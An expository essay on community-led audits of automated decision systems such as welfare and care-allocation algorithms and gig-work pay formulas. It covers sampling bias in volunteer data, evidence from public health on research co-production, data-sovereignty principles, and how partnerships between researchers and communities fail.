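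A third example shows more clearly why an auditor needs a partner. Eticas wanted to know whether ride-hailing apps charge more or provide worse service near Roma settlements. Official records do not show where many of these settlements are, partly because residents have good reason to avoid government surveys. The Fundación Secretariado Gitano, a long-established Roma organisation, had its own data on their locations and shared them. Communities sometimes have better records than governments do, but sharing them is risky, because a list of informal settlements could do a lot of harm if misused.

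### Finding out who is responsible

Before people can request records, they need to know who holds them. This is often unclear because agencies buy software, share databases and hire contractors. When the software company SAS announced in 2020 that it would help modernise VioGén, Eticas asked it for details. SAS refused, saying that the system belonged to the ministry, which had not been forthcoming either.

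Mapping projects try to trace these connections. In Los Angeles, the activists' map linked the police to Palantir and a university, so they criticised academics as well as officers. The immigration project that Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe also covered the laws and policies behind each link. Maps like these show where a campaign could apply pressure. For example, a university might be more sensitive to criticism than a police department.

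People can also map where a system is used. The Algorithmic Justice League, a US organisation that campaigns against harmful AI, asks air travellers to fill in a web form about face recognition at airport security. The authorities call the scans voluntary, and the reports can show whether staff give people a choice. Neither written policy nor an audit of the software's accuracy could show this.

### Making a court ask the questions

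Sometimes the people affected by a system and the government disagree about whether it uses an algorithm. In 2023 disabled Australians began a campaign against what they called RoboNDIS, the use of automated methods to draw up disability support plans. The government replied that there was "no massive algorithm program" behind the scheme. The agency uses a person's diagnosis and other details to produce an initial funding package, which staff can change. Van Toorn reports signs that staff often leave this package unchanged, which matters more to claimants than whether the government calls the method an algorithm.

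The campaigners chose the name to recall Robodebt, an earlier scheme that wrongly used data matching to look for overpaid benefits. Claimants brought a class action, which the government settled for 1.2 billion Australian dollars. In Britain, the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People has challenged how the Department for Work and Pensions selects disabled people for fraud investigations. Their situation is the closest real parallel to that of the county's applicants. The group was working with Foxglove, a legal non-profit, and seeking a judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully.

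Lawsuits can reveal how a system works because the agency has to explain itself to a judge. In Arkansas, a state programme that had allowed up to eight hours of home care a day switched in 2016 to an algorithm based on 286 questions. Some people with cerebral palsy dropped from eight hours to four or five. Legal Aid of Arkansas took the state to court and eventually got the system struck down. The code turned out to contain errors that left out conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. Clients already knew their care was no longer enough, but they could not have learned why from the letters they received.

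A court can also require that everyone affected get better information from then on. In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities sued after software cut their support budgets and the letters they received did not explain why. The court stopped the cuts. The state could not resume them until it had sent letters the court approved and let people copy the documents used to calculate their budgets.

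## Are the findings reliable, and do they hold elsewhere?

The Idaho claimants won the right to copy the state's own documents, so the state could hardly dispute the source of their evidence, but people who gather evidence themselves have to persuade others to believe it. Sceptics object that volunteers select themselves, that community partners have an interest in the result, that samples are small and local, and that outsiders often cannot check the data. These are real problems, although researcher-led studies have versions of most of them.

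### Who sends in the data

Suppose 1,000 people drive for an app in one city, and a new formula cuts pay for 300 of them, or 30 percent of drivers. A drivers' group asks everyone to send in their pay records. One in five of the drivers whose pay was cut responds, compared with one in ten of the others. The group receives 60 records that show a cut and 70 that do not, so it estimates that 46 percent of drivers lost pay. That estimate is far too high, even though every record is genuine and the arithmetic is correct.

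Collecting more records would not help, because the usual margin of error accounts for chance but not for people's reasons for taking part. For 130 records, the margin is about 9 points either way, so the group would report a range of 38 to 55 percent, which already misses the true figure. With 13,000 records from a larger workforce and the same imbalance, the range would narrow to 45 to 47 percent and still miss it.

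If a share *s* of the contributors had a pay cut, and people whose pay was cut are *k* times as likely to contribute, the true share is *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). Nobody normally knows *k*, but a group can try several values. In the study of Shipt's new pay formula, 41 percent of the contributing workers lost money. If losing money made workers twice as likely to contribute, the true figure would be about 26 percent, and if it made them three times as likely, about 19 percent. If fear of the company made them half as likely, it would be 58 percent. The finding that many workers lost money is therefore much more reliable than the figure of 41 percent.

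Self-selection matters less for some other claims. A single genuine receipt, whoever sent it, proves that a company once paid less than its old formula would have.

### Partners with an interest

Oliver, Kothari and Mays (2019) give the fullest version of the sceptics' case in *The dark side of coproduction*, which is about health research where people outside universities share the work. They warn that partners may press researchers to frame findings in a particular way, use a project to justify a decision they have already made, or stop the publication of results they dislike. A few confident people may dominate the discussions, and the questions they choose may be too local to interest anyone else. Researchers who resist these pressures still risk looking partisan.

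These warnings rest largely on experience, and Oliver and colleagues do not estimate how often the harms occur. They also complain that hardly anyone has evaluated the approach, so its harms are as poorly measured as its benefits.

In reply, *Lost in the shadows* objects that the critics define the approach too broadly and apply worries about powerful partners to work with patients and marginalised citizens. A health agency that can cut off a researcher's data has a kind of influence that a group of patients lacks. The reply also attributes much of the bad practice to conditions in universities rather than to the method. That may be right, but better conditions would not stop a tenants' union with a hearing next month from wanting a striking number from a study.

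An honest partner can still bias a result, because most studies involve choices with more than one reasonable answer. A pay cut could mean any fall in pay or only a fall of at least 5 percent, and the study could include or leave out drivers who worked for only a week. If a group tries ten combinations and publishes only the one with the highest figure, the result will mislead people even though every number is correct. A company's analysts can do the same by publishing only the lowest.

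### Reducing the bias

The most direct check is to compare the contributors with data from another source. For example, if the city's licensing data show that 400 of the 1,000 drivers work full-time, but full-timers sent in more than 40 percent of the records, the group can give each full-timer's records less weight so that the sample matches the workforce.

Whether weighting works depends on why people contributed. Suppose the new formula cut pay for 45 percent of full-time drivers and 20 percent of part-time drivers, which comes to the same 300 people. The table shows the result when drivers contribute because their pay was cut, as in the example above, and when full-timers are three times as likely to contribute as part-timers, whether or not their pay was cut.

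| What makes drivers more likely to contribute | Records | Share with a cut | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing pay | 130 | 46% | 45% |
| Working full-time | 180 | 37% | 30% |

Weighting gives exactly the right answer in the second case, where the difference appears in the licensing records, but does almost nothing in the first, because the records do not show which drivers are angry about their pay. To correct for that, the group would have to approach some randomly chosen drivers, perhaps paying them for their time, and compare their results with the volunteers'.

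A group can also track change over time. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues recommend regular measurement because it gives communities a baseline and shows whether a campaign is having any effect. If the same drivers send in their records every month, each month's figure may be wrong, but the trend will usually be more reliable because the sample stays the same.

Researchers can address the problem of convenient choices by publishing a protocol before the data arrive. The protocol states the question, the definition of a pay cut and the rules for leaving records out. Researchers can still change the plan, but readers can see that they did. For one health review discussed below, the reviewers registered a plan to include both randomised and non-randomised trials, then later included only randomised ones. They reported the change and explained that they wanted to use the strongest evidence.

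A partnership can write a new protocol for each round of research, so its members can still return to earlier steps as they learn, as community-based research expects. They can decide together what to measure, agree to publish the result whatever it is, and leave the calculation to someone who isn't running the campaign. This separates the analyst from people who could explain an odd record, but one solution is to ask them about the record without telling them how it would affect the total.

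### What researcher-led studies leave out

Now suppose a university asks the company for its records instead of relying on volunteers. Half of the 300 drivers who lost pay have quit, and so have one in ten of the others. The company's file covers only the 780 people who still drive, six times as many as the drivers' group reached, and 150 of them, or 19 percent, had a pay cut. This study would look more rigorous than the group's, but its figure is still 11 points too low, where the group's was 16 points too high. The error can occur without dishonesty by the university or the company, because the drivers who lost pay were more likely to have left before the count.

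Researcher-led studies often depend on other people's choices about what data to provide. A county decides which years of data to release, and a screening company decides which fields. *Advancing Community-Based Participatory Practice in Public Health* (American Public Health Association, 2024) notes that surveys of the whole population often limit the inclusion of small groups, such as American Indian and Alaska Native people, to save money. Many studies also plan their samples using census data, which undercount some marginalised groups. The association supports community participation, so it has an interest in the argument, but these flaws are well known.

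Biased selection of participants is also common in the smaller studies that researchers run themselves. *Recruiting participants for focus groups in health research* examined 80 studies, of which 29 reported biased selection and 14 reported that their results did not generalise. Only 15 of the 80 mentioned using any participatory principles, so at least 14 of the 29 with biased selection were conventional studies. Researchers, like communities, can have an interest in the result. Two of the three researchers on the newest evaluation of Allegheny County's screening tool had built the tool.

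Defenders of participation also argue that it can make findings more accurate. In *The Three Rs*, Balazs and Morello-Frosch (2013) use two cases from environmental health to argue that it strengthens the rigour, relevance and reach of science. Participation could, for example, correct the categories used in an analysis. APHA notes that communities may draw their boundaries differently from the administrative ones that agencies use to group data. If a county's reporting areas split a neighbourhood in two, a cluster of wrongly flagged applicants might look like two small, unremarkable numbers. Residents could tell the analyst to combine the two areas.

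A study may also not need to apply elsewhere. The flagged applicants want to know how long their own county withholds payments, and the answer is useful to them even if the next county pays promptly. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe a tension between the widely applicable findings that universities reward and the problems communities bring to them, which differ from place to place.

This is a good reply to the complaint that samples are local, but not to the complaint that they are biased. The drivers' 46 percent figure is wrong even for their own city. If they used it in a negotiation and the company opened its full records, they would lose the argument, even though 300 people did have their pay cut.

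### The evidence from public health

Public health researchers have tested the benefits of participation far more often than computing researchers have. Most public health reviews measure whether a health programme works better when the community helps to create or run it, and very few measure whether participation makes research findings more accurate.

Jagosh, Macaulay and colleagues (2012) conducted a realist review, a method for studying how and in what circumstances something works instead of averaging its effects. From 7,167 abstracts they selected 23 research partnerships, described in 276 publications. They found that partnerships could make research better suited to the local culture, improve recruitment, raise the quality of the work over time and keep projects going after the funding ended. In some partnerships, disagreement led to useful negotiation. The benefits depended on context,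 and some partnerships in the review did not get them. The review gives no effect sizes and its sample was chosen for variety, so it is stronger evidence that these benefits are possible than that they are typical.

Other reviews pooled numerical results:

- O’Mara-Eves, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *The effectiveness of community engagement in public health interventions for disadvantaged groups*, combined 131 controlled trials of health programmes.
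- Halvorsrud, Kucharska and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying evidence of effectiveness in the co-creation of research*, combined 26 studies in which patients or residents helped to design or carry out the research.
- Anieto, Dall and colleagues (2025), in *The effectiveness of co-created lifestyle interventions in improving health behaviour*, combined 16 randomised trials with 2,201 people who had long-term illnesses. This is the review that changed its protocol.

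All three report results as standardised mean differences. A value of 0.33 means that people in the programme did a third of a standard deviation better, on average, than the comparison group. Standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the programme did better than about 63 percent of the comparison group.

| Review | Effect on healthy behaviour | Effect on health |
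|---|---|---|
| O’Mara-Eves and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Halvorsrud and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.25 (physical), 0.12 (mental, not significant) |
| Anieto and colleagues, under six months | 0.49 | 0.21 (physical), 0.29 (mental) |
| Anieto and colleagues, six months or more | 0.21 | 0.11 (physical, not significant), 0.19 (mental) |

The effects are mostly small to moderate and tend to fade. O'Mara-Eves's team could pool follow-up results only for behaviour, from 20 studies. The average effect was 0.09, with an uncertainty range that included zero, and the reviewers thought this average meant little because the studies varied so much.

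It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from participation. Most trials compared an engaged programme with usual care, a waiting list or a different programme, so any decent programme might have beaten the alternative. Only 13 of the 131 trials in O'Mara-Eves's review isolated the community's contribution, for example by having either peers or health professionals deliver the same material. Their average effect was 0.34, almost the same as the 0.33 in the other trials. This suggests that engagement contributes something, but 13 trials are few, and most provide little evidence about sharing decisions. Anieto's team accepted any kind of comparison group, so they could not separate the effect of participation from that of the programme either.

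O'Mara-Eves's review gives little support to the idea that more community control over decisions always produces better results. Programmes delivered by community members had an average effect of 0.47 on behaviour, compared with 0.31 where the community had identified the problem itself and 0.25 where organisers had consulted it on the design. These differences were not statistically significant overall. The programmes delivered by community members were also much smaller and probably more intensive, which could explain their larger effect.

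Some smaller reviews report higher success rates, which is a reason for caution. *Exploring the role of community engagement* found positive results in 21 of 24 studies, and *The processes and impacts of co-designed health interventions*, on projects with Pacific peoples, found them in 19 of 21. Of the 11 Pacific studies that measured changes in health, seven did not assign people to groups at random. Researchers may also be less likely to write up a failed partnership. O'Mara-Eves's team found that less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of unreported failures. The team thinks its search for unpublished reports reduced this problem.

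### Recruitment and accuracy

The evidence on recruitment is more relevant to studies of software, many of which depend on people agreeing to share data. Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention*, found that involving patients or the public raised the odds of joining a clinical trial by a factor of 1.16, with a plausible range of 1.01 to 1.34. If 20 of every 100 people approached would have joined anyway, involvement would add two or three more. The result for keeping people in a trial was inconclusive.

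Involving people in the research had a much larger effect on enrolment when they had the illness under study. Their involvement multiplied the odds of joining by 3.14, compared with 1.07 when the people involved did not have the illness. If 20 in 100 people would otherwise have joined, the larger effect would raise that to about 44. But Crocker and colleagues call the comparison exploratory, and it includes non-randomised studies.

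Crocker and colleagues also counted very different activities as involvement. In one study, researchers asked women already taking part in a large health project to recruit their husbands. In another, a patient advocate sat on a panel at one seminar for doctors. In a third, community advocates designed and led the recruitment. The average of 1.16 comes only from studies that assigned people at random, and Crocker and colleagues note that random assignment is impractical for many kinds of involvement, such as helping in the early stages of a trial's design. We can therefore learn little about shared control from the average.

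There are many claims that working with communities makes findings more accurate, but few measurements. Of the 50 reviews that Halvorsrud's team examined, 62 percent listed more valid or reliable research as an aim of working with communities, but reviews rarely tested whether projects had met their aims. *Participatory approaches in the development of health interventions for migrants* reports that the most common benefit in the studies it covers was that the programme suited people better, but that this was only asserted.

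Most projects could not test whether joint interpretation makes findings more accurate, because they did not interpret results jointly. Partners helped with evaluation in only three of Halvorsrud's 26 studies. According to *The Role of Power in Co‐Approaches to Health Research*, a 2023 review by Riccardi and colleagues found that randomised trials using community-based participatory research rarely involved the community in collecting or analysing data.

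Patient partners contributed to Crocker's review even though it was highly technical. They helped choose its question, define involvement and decide which other influences might distort the results. They reported only a limited understanding of the statistics, but most of the choices that determined what the review could find did not require it.

### From health programmes to software

The recruitment result is the most likely to apply to research on automated decision systems. The suggested reasons for it, such as clearer information and the endorsement of someone in the same situation, should matter at least as much to a driver deciding whether to hand over an account login. The effects on health behaviour carry over much less well. They come from programmes meant to change what people do, such as helping them give up smoking, while an audit is meant to describe what a county or company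 is doing, and a workshop that makes applicants feel more confident does not make an estimate of the score's error rate more accurate.

None of these health reviews compares a participatory audit with a researcher-led audit of the same software. A fair comparison would need a system whose true error rate will eventually be known. For instance, the county could ask a university team and an applicants' group to estimate separately how often its score flags honest people, then check both estimates against its files.

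Findings about software can also apply elsewhere more directly than findings about health programmes, which vary from town to town, because two states can run identical code. The Arkansas home-care algorithm wrongly left out conditions such as cerebral palsy, an error that would have affected clients in any other state using the same version. A local group that starts with one person's letter can therefore find a fault that matters beyond its own area.

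The share of people a system harms is much less likely to hold elsewhere, because it depends on who lives in a place and how staff use the software. Even within Allegheny County, experienced and inexperienced screeners responded differently to the same score. Findings also go out of date when a company updates its model. A group that wants its work to last could publish its method so that people in other places, or in the same place two years later, can collect their own data and compare results.

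### Who may see the data

Other researchers can check a study more thoroughly if they have its data. Many funders therefore require researchers to share data, and many scientists follow the FAIR principles, which call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable (easy to combine with other data) and reusable. Sharing data is also a good defence against the charge of advocacy, because critics can repeat the calculations.

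Releasing data can also expose the people who contributed it. A driver's trip history may reveal their home address even without a name. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that community work often requires researchers to protect the data and limit who uses what the work produces. They advise researchers to put the community's benefit and ownership ahead of wide release.

Indigenous peoples have developed the most complete rules on who controls research data. First Nations in Canada follow the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. Possession means that the nation holds the data itself, so its control doesn't depend on a university keeping a promise. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance intended them to complement the FAIR principles, which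 aim to make data easy to use but do not address who benefits from it or who may refuse its use.

These rules respond to two harms. APHA quotes the Urban Indian Health Institute's complaint that tribal nations are "eliminated in the data" and that others use the little data available to harm them. Keeping all the data secret would address the misuse but leave the nations missing from the data. The nations seek the authority to decide who counts them and for what purpose. At the workshop Venkatasubramanian's team organised, one speaker described developing language technology according to an Indigenous community's own priorities.

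Most groups affected by software have no government to exercise such authority, and may struggle to protect data they hold. Workshop participants worried about how research data are secured, and pointed to reports that funding for non-profits often includes no money set aside for security. A tenants' association that keeps data on a shared laptop could protect them less well than the university it distrusts. Partners can also put each other's privacy at risk. Oliver and colleagues warn that partners may ask which individuals took part or what someone said, which researchers have usually promised not to reveal.

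A group has several workable options between releasing all its data and keeping it secret. It can publish its code, its protocol and tables that combine enough people to hide any individual. It can let an independent statistician rerun the analysis on a secure computer and report whether the figures match. A committee of contributors could decide on requests for the full records and publish its reasons when it refuses one. The committee needs the power to protect people from exposure, but if it can also refuse a checker because of what they might conclude, sceptics will have good reason to distrust the findings.

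## How do partnerships between researchers and communities fail?

An agreement about who may see the data protects people only while the partnership behind it lasts. The computing scholars, advocates and community members at the Computing Community Consortium's 2023 workshop described partnerships going wrong at every stage, starting with the grant application.

In their report on the workshop, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues do not attribute remarks to individuals, and they largely avoided inviting people from industry and government. Both choices probably made the discussion franker. But nobody can check a particular story with the researchers it concerns, and the complaints do not show how common each failure is. They also set out seven mechanisms for better collaboration.

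| Mechanism | What it asks of researchers |
|---|---|
| No free labour | Pay community members, or give them something else they value. |
| Goal alignment | Make sure partners want compatible things from the project, and let people leave at any time. |
| Leadership by community members | Make them co-leaders who help to design the questions and the process. |
| No group is a monolith | Do not treat a few people's views as everyone's. |
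| Common language | Agree on terms, perhaps with one person whose task is to help members understand each other. |
| Clarity about roles | Settle goals and expectations at the start, and exchange feedback often. |
| Recourse for harm | Agree in advance how to repair harm or a broken agreement. |

### Before there is any money

Researchers named one participant's organisation as a collaborator in a grant proposal without ever contacting it. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues think this can happen when researchers have to name a community partner but have little incentive to form an equal partnership. They recommend that funders weigh community participation and leadership about as heavily as scientific merit, and ask for evidence that the community helped design the proposal. They also want community members to sit on review panels and to be able to lead grants.

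A tougher requirement could backfire by giving researchers more reason to name partners who aren't really involved. Funders could guard against invented partners by writing to each group named in a proposal and asking what it has agreed to do. Real involvement is harder to secure because community groups have to put in time before there is any money to pay for it. A tenants' association could spend ten evenings on a proposal that the funder then rejects. The team also recommends that universities use their own funds for small grants to build relationships with communities, and these grants could pay for those evenings.

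### Who is in the room

Researchers often ask the same few people to speak for a whole group, which workshop participants called tokenisation. These people may not share the group's interests, and their views may be closer to what the researchers hoped to hear. Sometimes nobody from the group speaks. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues cite the accessibility advocate Chancey Fleet, who described how people justified the wide use of face recognition by pointing to the needs of blind people, without consulting any.

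Inviting more people helps, but an invitation never reaches everyone. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) observe in *Power to the People?*, a critical history of participation in AI, that the people left out are typically the worst-off, including those who read poorly, have no spare time or lack the right contacts. Online-only invitations make this worse. Workshop participants recalled that some older Black adults without internet access missed information about COVID vaccinations, and the workshop's report recommends that researchers always offer an alternative to digital contact. A notice with a phone number, posted in the benefits office, might reach flagged applicants who would never see a university's web page.

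An open invitation may bring very few people. *When no one shows up (at first)* (Munarini, 2025) describes three workshops on equity in hiring software. Fourteen AI practitioners came to one. Another was for young people who identified with a group that might face discrimination in hiring. Ten had registered, but only one person was there at the starting time. Three more arrived over the next forty minutes, two of whom had not registered, so only two of the ten registrants came. The third workshop, also for young people, had eleven participants.

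Nobody paid the participants or the youth organisation that helped to recruit them. Munarini chose not to collect email addresses, so that people worried about their privacy would feel able to come, and therefore could not send reminders. Four people came, which gave them more time to talk about their own experiences, and one volunteered to help run the next session.

Munarini concludes that the diversity of a group matters more than its size. That may be right for a discussion, but four people cannot show which problems are common among job applicants. The paper's main remedy is to hold the workshop within a larger event, as happened with the better-attended sessions. Such events already have an audience, though it may not include the people whom hiring software rejects most often.

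### Studying harms that people already know about

Workshop participants complained that even when funders invite research on communities' concerns, they often want it to identify harms. Many communities already know these harms and need money to deal with them. Yet Venkatasubramanian and colleagues defend research that only identifies harms against critics who think it is useless without a solution. Both positions make sense, depending on who lacks the knowledge. The county's flagged applicants already know that an investigation leaves them short of rent money, but they might need a study to learn how many families lose their homes while they wait.

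Asking people for evidence can burden them. In *Getting Ourselves Together* (2021), Pierre, Crooks and colleagues look back critically at their own work on killings by police in Los Angeles County. Official records were incomplete and out of date, so in 2014 four of them began to examine the data and invited the public to help make sense of their findings. More than 50 people came. Local groups had already been going door to door to collect accounts of police violence, and two of these groups wanted to abolish the institutions responsible for the violence and had no wish to improve the official data.

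Pierre and colleagues use the term "epistemic burden" for the work that research demands of people when it asks them to supply knowledge. They describe three types:

- Organisers spend energy on educating researchers that they could have spent on their own work.
- Researchers dismiss what organisers tell them, sometimes with hostility. The Los Angeles team was not openly hostile, but admits that it neglected the call for abolition and gave the door-to-door accounts less weight than official data.
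- Researchers receive recognition for the work, while organisers go unrecognised because people expect it of them.

The team now thinks it could have started from the groups' own material, for example by helping to preserve the accounts or bringing officials to meet the organisers. But the researchers admit they never asked whether the groups would have wanted this. Groups may also have good reasons to supply numbers. An official who dismisses fifty personal accounts may respond to a count, as the Shipt workers hoped when they pooled their receipts. The burden of supplying numbers is easier to justify when the group has chosen that strategy itself.

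Repeated accounts of harm can also change how a community sees itself. Tuck (2009), in *Suspending Damage*, an open letter to Native, urban and other communities, calls for a moratorium on "damage-centered" research, which documents people's pain or loss in the hope of winning redress. Tuck compares it to a lawsuit, in which an injured person has to prove the injury to get compensation. Tuck asks whether the gains actually arrive, and whether they outweigh the long-term harm of people thinking of themselves as broken.

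One of Tuck's examples is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case in which the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. Lawyers argued that segregation had injured Black children, citing a 1940s finding by the psychologists Kenneth and Mamie Clark that Black children aged three to five preferred white dolls to black ones. According to Tuck, an earlier version of the study had also found that white children of the same age preferred black dolls, and that Black children preferred black dolls by the age of seven. Including those findings would have described the children more fully but weakened the legal argument.

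Tuck wants research to record people's hopes and choices along with their losses. Earlier studies had treated the GED, an alternative to a high school diploma, as having little value. Young researchers in a New York project found that students also valued it as a way out of schools that had treated them badly, and that school staff had encouraged some students to leave because those students seemed unlikely to pass their exams.

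People challenging a system in court would find a moratorium hard to accept. The Arkansas claimants who lost hours of home care had to show that the algorithm had harmed them. Tuck accepts that research exposing inhumane conditions once had its place. Researchers could reduce the harm of such research by describing the system's failures in more detail than the applicants' hardships. In a report on the county's score, they could write at length about false matches and six-week delays and very little about the applicants' debts and illnesses, which the county's files already record.

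### Tasks that do not fit the people

Harrington, Erete and Piper ran into other problems in Chicago, in workshops that local partners had helped to plan. In one series, 13 older Black people on low incomes met over five weeks to discuss health at the centre where they lived. The researchers chose activities similar to the centre's usual arts and crafts, but participants found the coloured pencils and markers belittling. One resident compared the exercise to "an elementary school activity".

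The researchers also asked residents to come up with ideas without worrying about money or practicality. Residents who had lived with too little money and too few options found this difficult, and it did not seem to lead to anything useful. The residents eventually drafted a petition to the housing authority. Harrington's team values such results and recommends judging a project by the community's own idea of success, even if the solution is not technical. That may be difficult with a computing grant, because many funders of this research give priority to computing and engineering.

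Some residents withheld information because they worried that management might not renew their leases if they complained too much about problems such as mould in the carpets. Harrington and her co-authors suggest letting people tell the stories they consider important, without pressing for complete honesty. This leaves gaps, and a health study that misses the mould could reach the wrong conclusion. But residents could lose their homes by mentioning it, and researchers risk nothing comparable. An anonymous checklist could collect the same information more safely.

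### Paying people, and paying them safely

Recent experience in London suggests that unpaid work is harder to correct than it ought to be. In *Unpacking HDRC Shared Lessons*, Cloutterbuck (2026) describes how six boroughs involve residents in research on the causes of ill health, such as poor housing. Four of them each receive £5 million over five years from a national health research funder to build up such research. People in all six agreed that unpaid research leaves out anyone who cannot afford to volunteer. Lambeth pays its community researchers the London Living Wage, and Ealing pays 23 community researchers professional day rates.

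Getting money to residents is difficult because councils and universities designed their payment systems for large contractors. A resident owed £20 for a two-hour workshop may first have to go through a six-week process to become an approved supplier. In one borough, a policy meant to fix this stalled for two years because the funder's guidance on rates changed faster than the council could adapt. Cloutterbuck recommends a separate system for small payments.

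Payment can also harm the person who receives it, because means-tested benefits may fall when income rises. If a benefit drops by 50p for every extra pound, a £100 fee leaves the resident only £50 better off, and a £50 childcare bill would use up the rest. The county's flagged applicants could face a worse problem, since the software that scores them might count a university payment as undeclared income. Before anyone accepts money, the partners should work out how it would affect that person's benefits. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues suggest asking each person what they value most, which might be cash, privacy or authorship.

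Payment can also put pressure on people. According to the workshop's report, someone who needs to feed a family may not be free to refuse when researchers offer to pay for personal data. Lowering the fee would weaken the pressure but underpay those who accept. A better solution is to pay people for attending, whether or not they agree to share anything.

Cloutterbuck also writes that neighbours may begin to see a paid resident as part of the council. This should matter less if a community organisation holds the budget and pays its own researchers. Workshop participants wanted funders to give money directly to community collaborators, although a small organisation would then have to do the accounts.

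### Advice that nobody has to take

Some workshop participants felt that researchers valued them more while setting up a project than while carrying it out. This is plausible, because naming a community partner helps researchers win a grant, while the partner's objections can slow the work that follows. Some also found that they could not withdraw once the work was under way and had no safe way to report problems. Many community members had seen researchers ask for their advice and then ignore it, as happened to the unpaid reviewer whose criticism of a paper about sex workers changed nothing.

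Venkatasubramanian and colleagues recommend that partners agree at the start on roles, expectations and explicit steps for repairing harm. They do not specify who would enforce the agreement. A university could, but it also has an interest in protecting its researchers and their grants. The partners might do better to give the community group rights in the agreement itself, such as the right to withdraw its name and data or to publish a dissent next to the article. These rights are most useful early, since a group cannot take back data that others have already downloaded.

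### When the grant ends

Harrington and colleagues use the term "research abandonment" for when a team collects its data and is never heard from again. Residents of the Chicago centre had experienced this with other universities. One complained that after a survey "we never know what they do with it". Some were old enough to remember when Northwestern University, where two of the three researchers worked, studied Black people who could not get medical care there. The new team had to answer for this history from the start.

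Members of the team spent several months before the study handing out food and attending meetings at the centre. After the study, they gave residents a one-page summary that included health resources. In a second series of workshops, 55 people discussed city technology. Erete then used the findings to press for an annual grant for small community-led non-profits, and joined the grant's committee.

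Staying in touch takes a lot of work. Residents asked Erete for favours such as giving talks at a church or helping at an understaffed food pantry, and kept questioning whether the research was useful beyond academic publications. Harrington's team warns that abandonment "seems inevitable" unless universities give more credit for what researchers do before and after a study.

In March 2020, Pierre and colleagues learned how a community partner saw their project when student researchers interviewed an organiser from a youth group that had taken part. By then the group had persuaded California to open reports of killings by police to public records requests, and its volunteers were transcribing the reports into a database. The organiser was angry that academics and journalists used the database without crediting the group or naming the people killed. Academics had also won grants for work that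 bereaved families had been doing for years.

*Getting Ourselves Together* acknowledges that the earlier project brought the research team publications, grants and stronger job applications, and that all but one of its members had since left Los Angeles for their careers. It recommends naming organisers in articles or making them co-authors, including money for community groups in grant budgets, and training the groups to apply for grants themselves. Even so, its five authors are all academics, and the community organisations appear in the acknowledgements.

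A community that has this experience several times may stop cooperating, a reaction known as research fatigue. Some communities face a higher risk because researchers tend to return to the same places. Tuck reports that youth organisations across the United States had noticed a striking increase in requests from researchers, and urges communities to set their own ethical guidelines and decide what role, if any, academics should have. Researchers could ask less of communities by finding out what earlier projects in the same neighbourhood learned, if those results are available.

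### Why the same failures recur

Funding rules do more to explain these failures than bad faith, which is unlikely to be the main cause because many of the researchers in these accounts meant well. Workshop participants pointed out that the rules make it easier to pay students than community members, and that they may not cover the cost of a community liaison who is neither a student nor an academic.

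That is a serious omission, because someone has to carry messages between institutions that work at different speeds. One university employee in Tower Hamlets called the role "the ferryman". Cloutterbuck describes people in this role explaining to a council officer why a group needs six more weeks, and to a professor why a resident's story counts as data. Some of the London boroughs pay staff to do this. In others, committed employees do it beyond their normal duties, and the relationships may end when they leave.

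Universities promote researchers for grants, teaching and publications. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues want them to consider evidence from community partners as well, such as a letter about how a researcher treated them. They point out that promotion committees already consider software and patents. But a group that depends on a researcher for its next grant may feel obliged to write a favorable letter. A committee could learn more by asking partners from projects that finished a few years earlier, who have less to lose.

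Building trust also takes longer than many grants allow. The workshop's report recommends longer funding, and evaluation that does not rely only on publications and presentations. But a long grant to one partnership uses money that might have funded several, and the software may change before the partners finish. Funding in stages would help, starting with a small grant to find out whether the partners can work together.

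Studying automated decision systems is also difficult because governments often pay for both the systems and the research. Workshop participants thought this made it hard for academics to criticise a public system, or even to question whether it addresses the right problem. Corporate funding can have a similar influence. Harrington's team suggests seeking funding from foundations concerned with advocacy and social justice, though foundations also have their own priorities.

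Reliance on a single public funder became a more obvious risk in April 2025, when the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began to cancel grants that did not fit its new priorities, including grants on diversity, equity and inclusion. The NSF had supported the 2023 workshop, Harrington's research and part of the food rescue project in Pittsburgh. When researchers lose a grant halfway through a project, their community partners stop hearing from them as suddenly as if the researchers had lost interest. Universities could reduce the harm by paying community partners early and agreeing from the start to return their data if the funding stops.

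### Participation-washing and co-optation

Some organisers use participation mainly for the approval it seems to give them. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn computing researchers against this kind of participation-washing. They point to international development, where powerful agencies had manufactured consent among local people, and to urban planning, where some cities require public workshops before issuing a permit and experts may ignore what people tell them there. They divide participation in machine learning into three kinds:

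- **Work.** People label images, correct errors or solve the puzzles that prove a web user is human. Often they have not agreed to improve anyone's software, and nobody pays them.
- **Consultation.** Organisers ask people for their views during a short project.
- **Justice.** Partners work together over a long period, with benefits for all of them.

Sloane and colleagues call it participation-washing when an organiser gets free work or a quick consultation and describes it as a just partnership. They want companies to ask people for consent to the work they already do, offer an alternative, and pay those who agree.

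They also identify a conflict between participation and the way software companies grow. A company makes more money if it can sell a product in new places without adding much cost, but consulting each new community costs money. A tenant-screening company might spend a year consulting renters in Boston, then sell the same score to landlords in fifty other cities. Renters in those cities would have had no say, although the company could truthfully describe its product as designed with renters.

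Genuine participation can still end up serving someone else, which is known as co-optation. Birhane and colleagues trace an early form to the British empire, whose officials in Africa governed through local chiefs in the 1920s. This made colonial rule appear participatory while requiring people to obey it. A modern project to improve machine translation for African languages faces a milder version of the risk. More than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves online, voted on meeting agendas, and supplied and checked the data. Because they share their results, companies with far more computing power could turn the data into products without benefiting the people who speak the languages.

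Māori speakers in New Zealand avoided this by keeping their data from companies. In ten days in 2018, they recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then set rules that any technology using the recordings must be built by Māori people and primarily benefit them. This protects their control over the language's future, but they have to find the engineers and money themselves.

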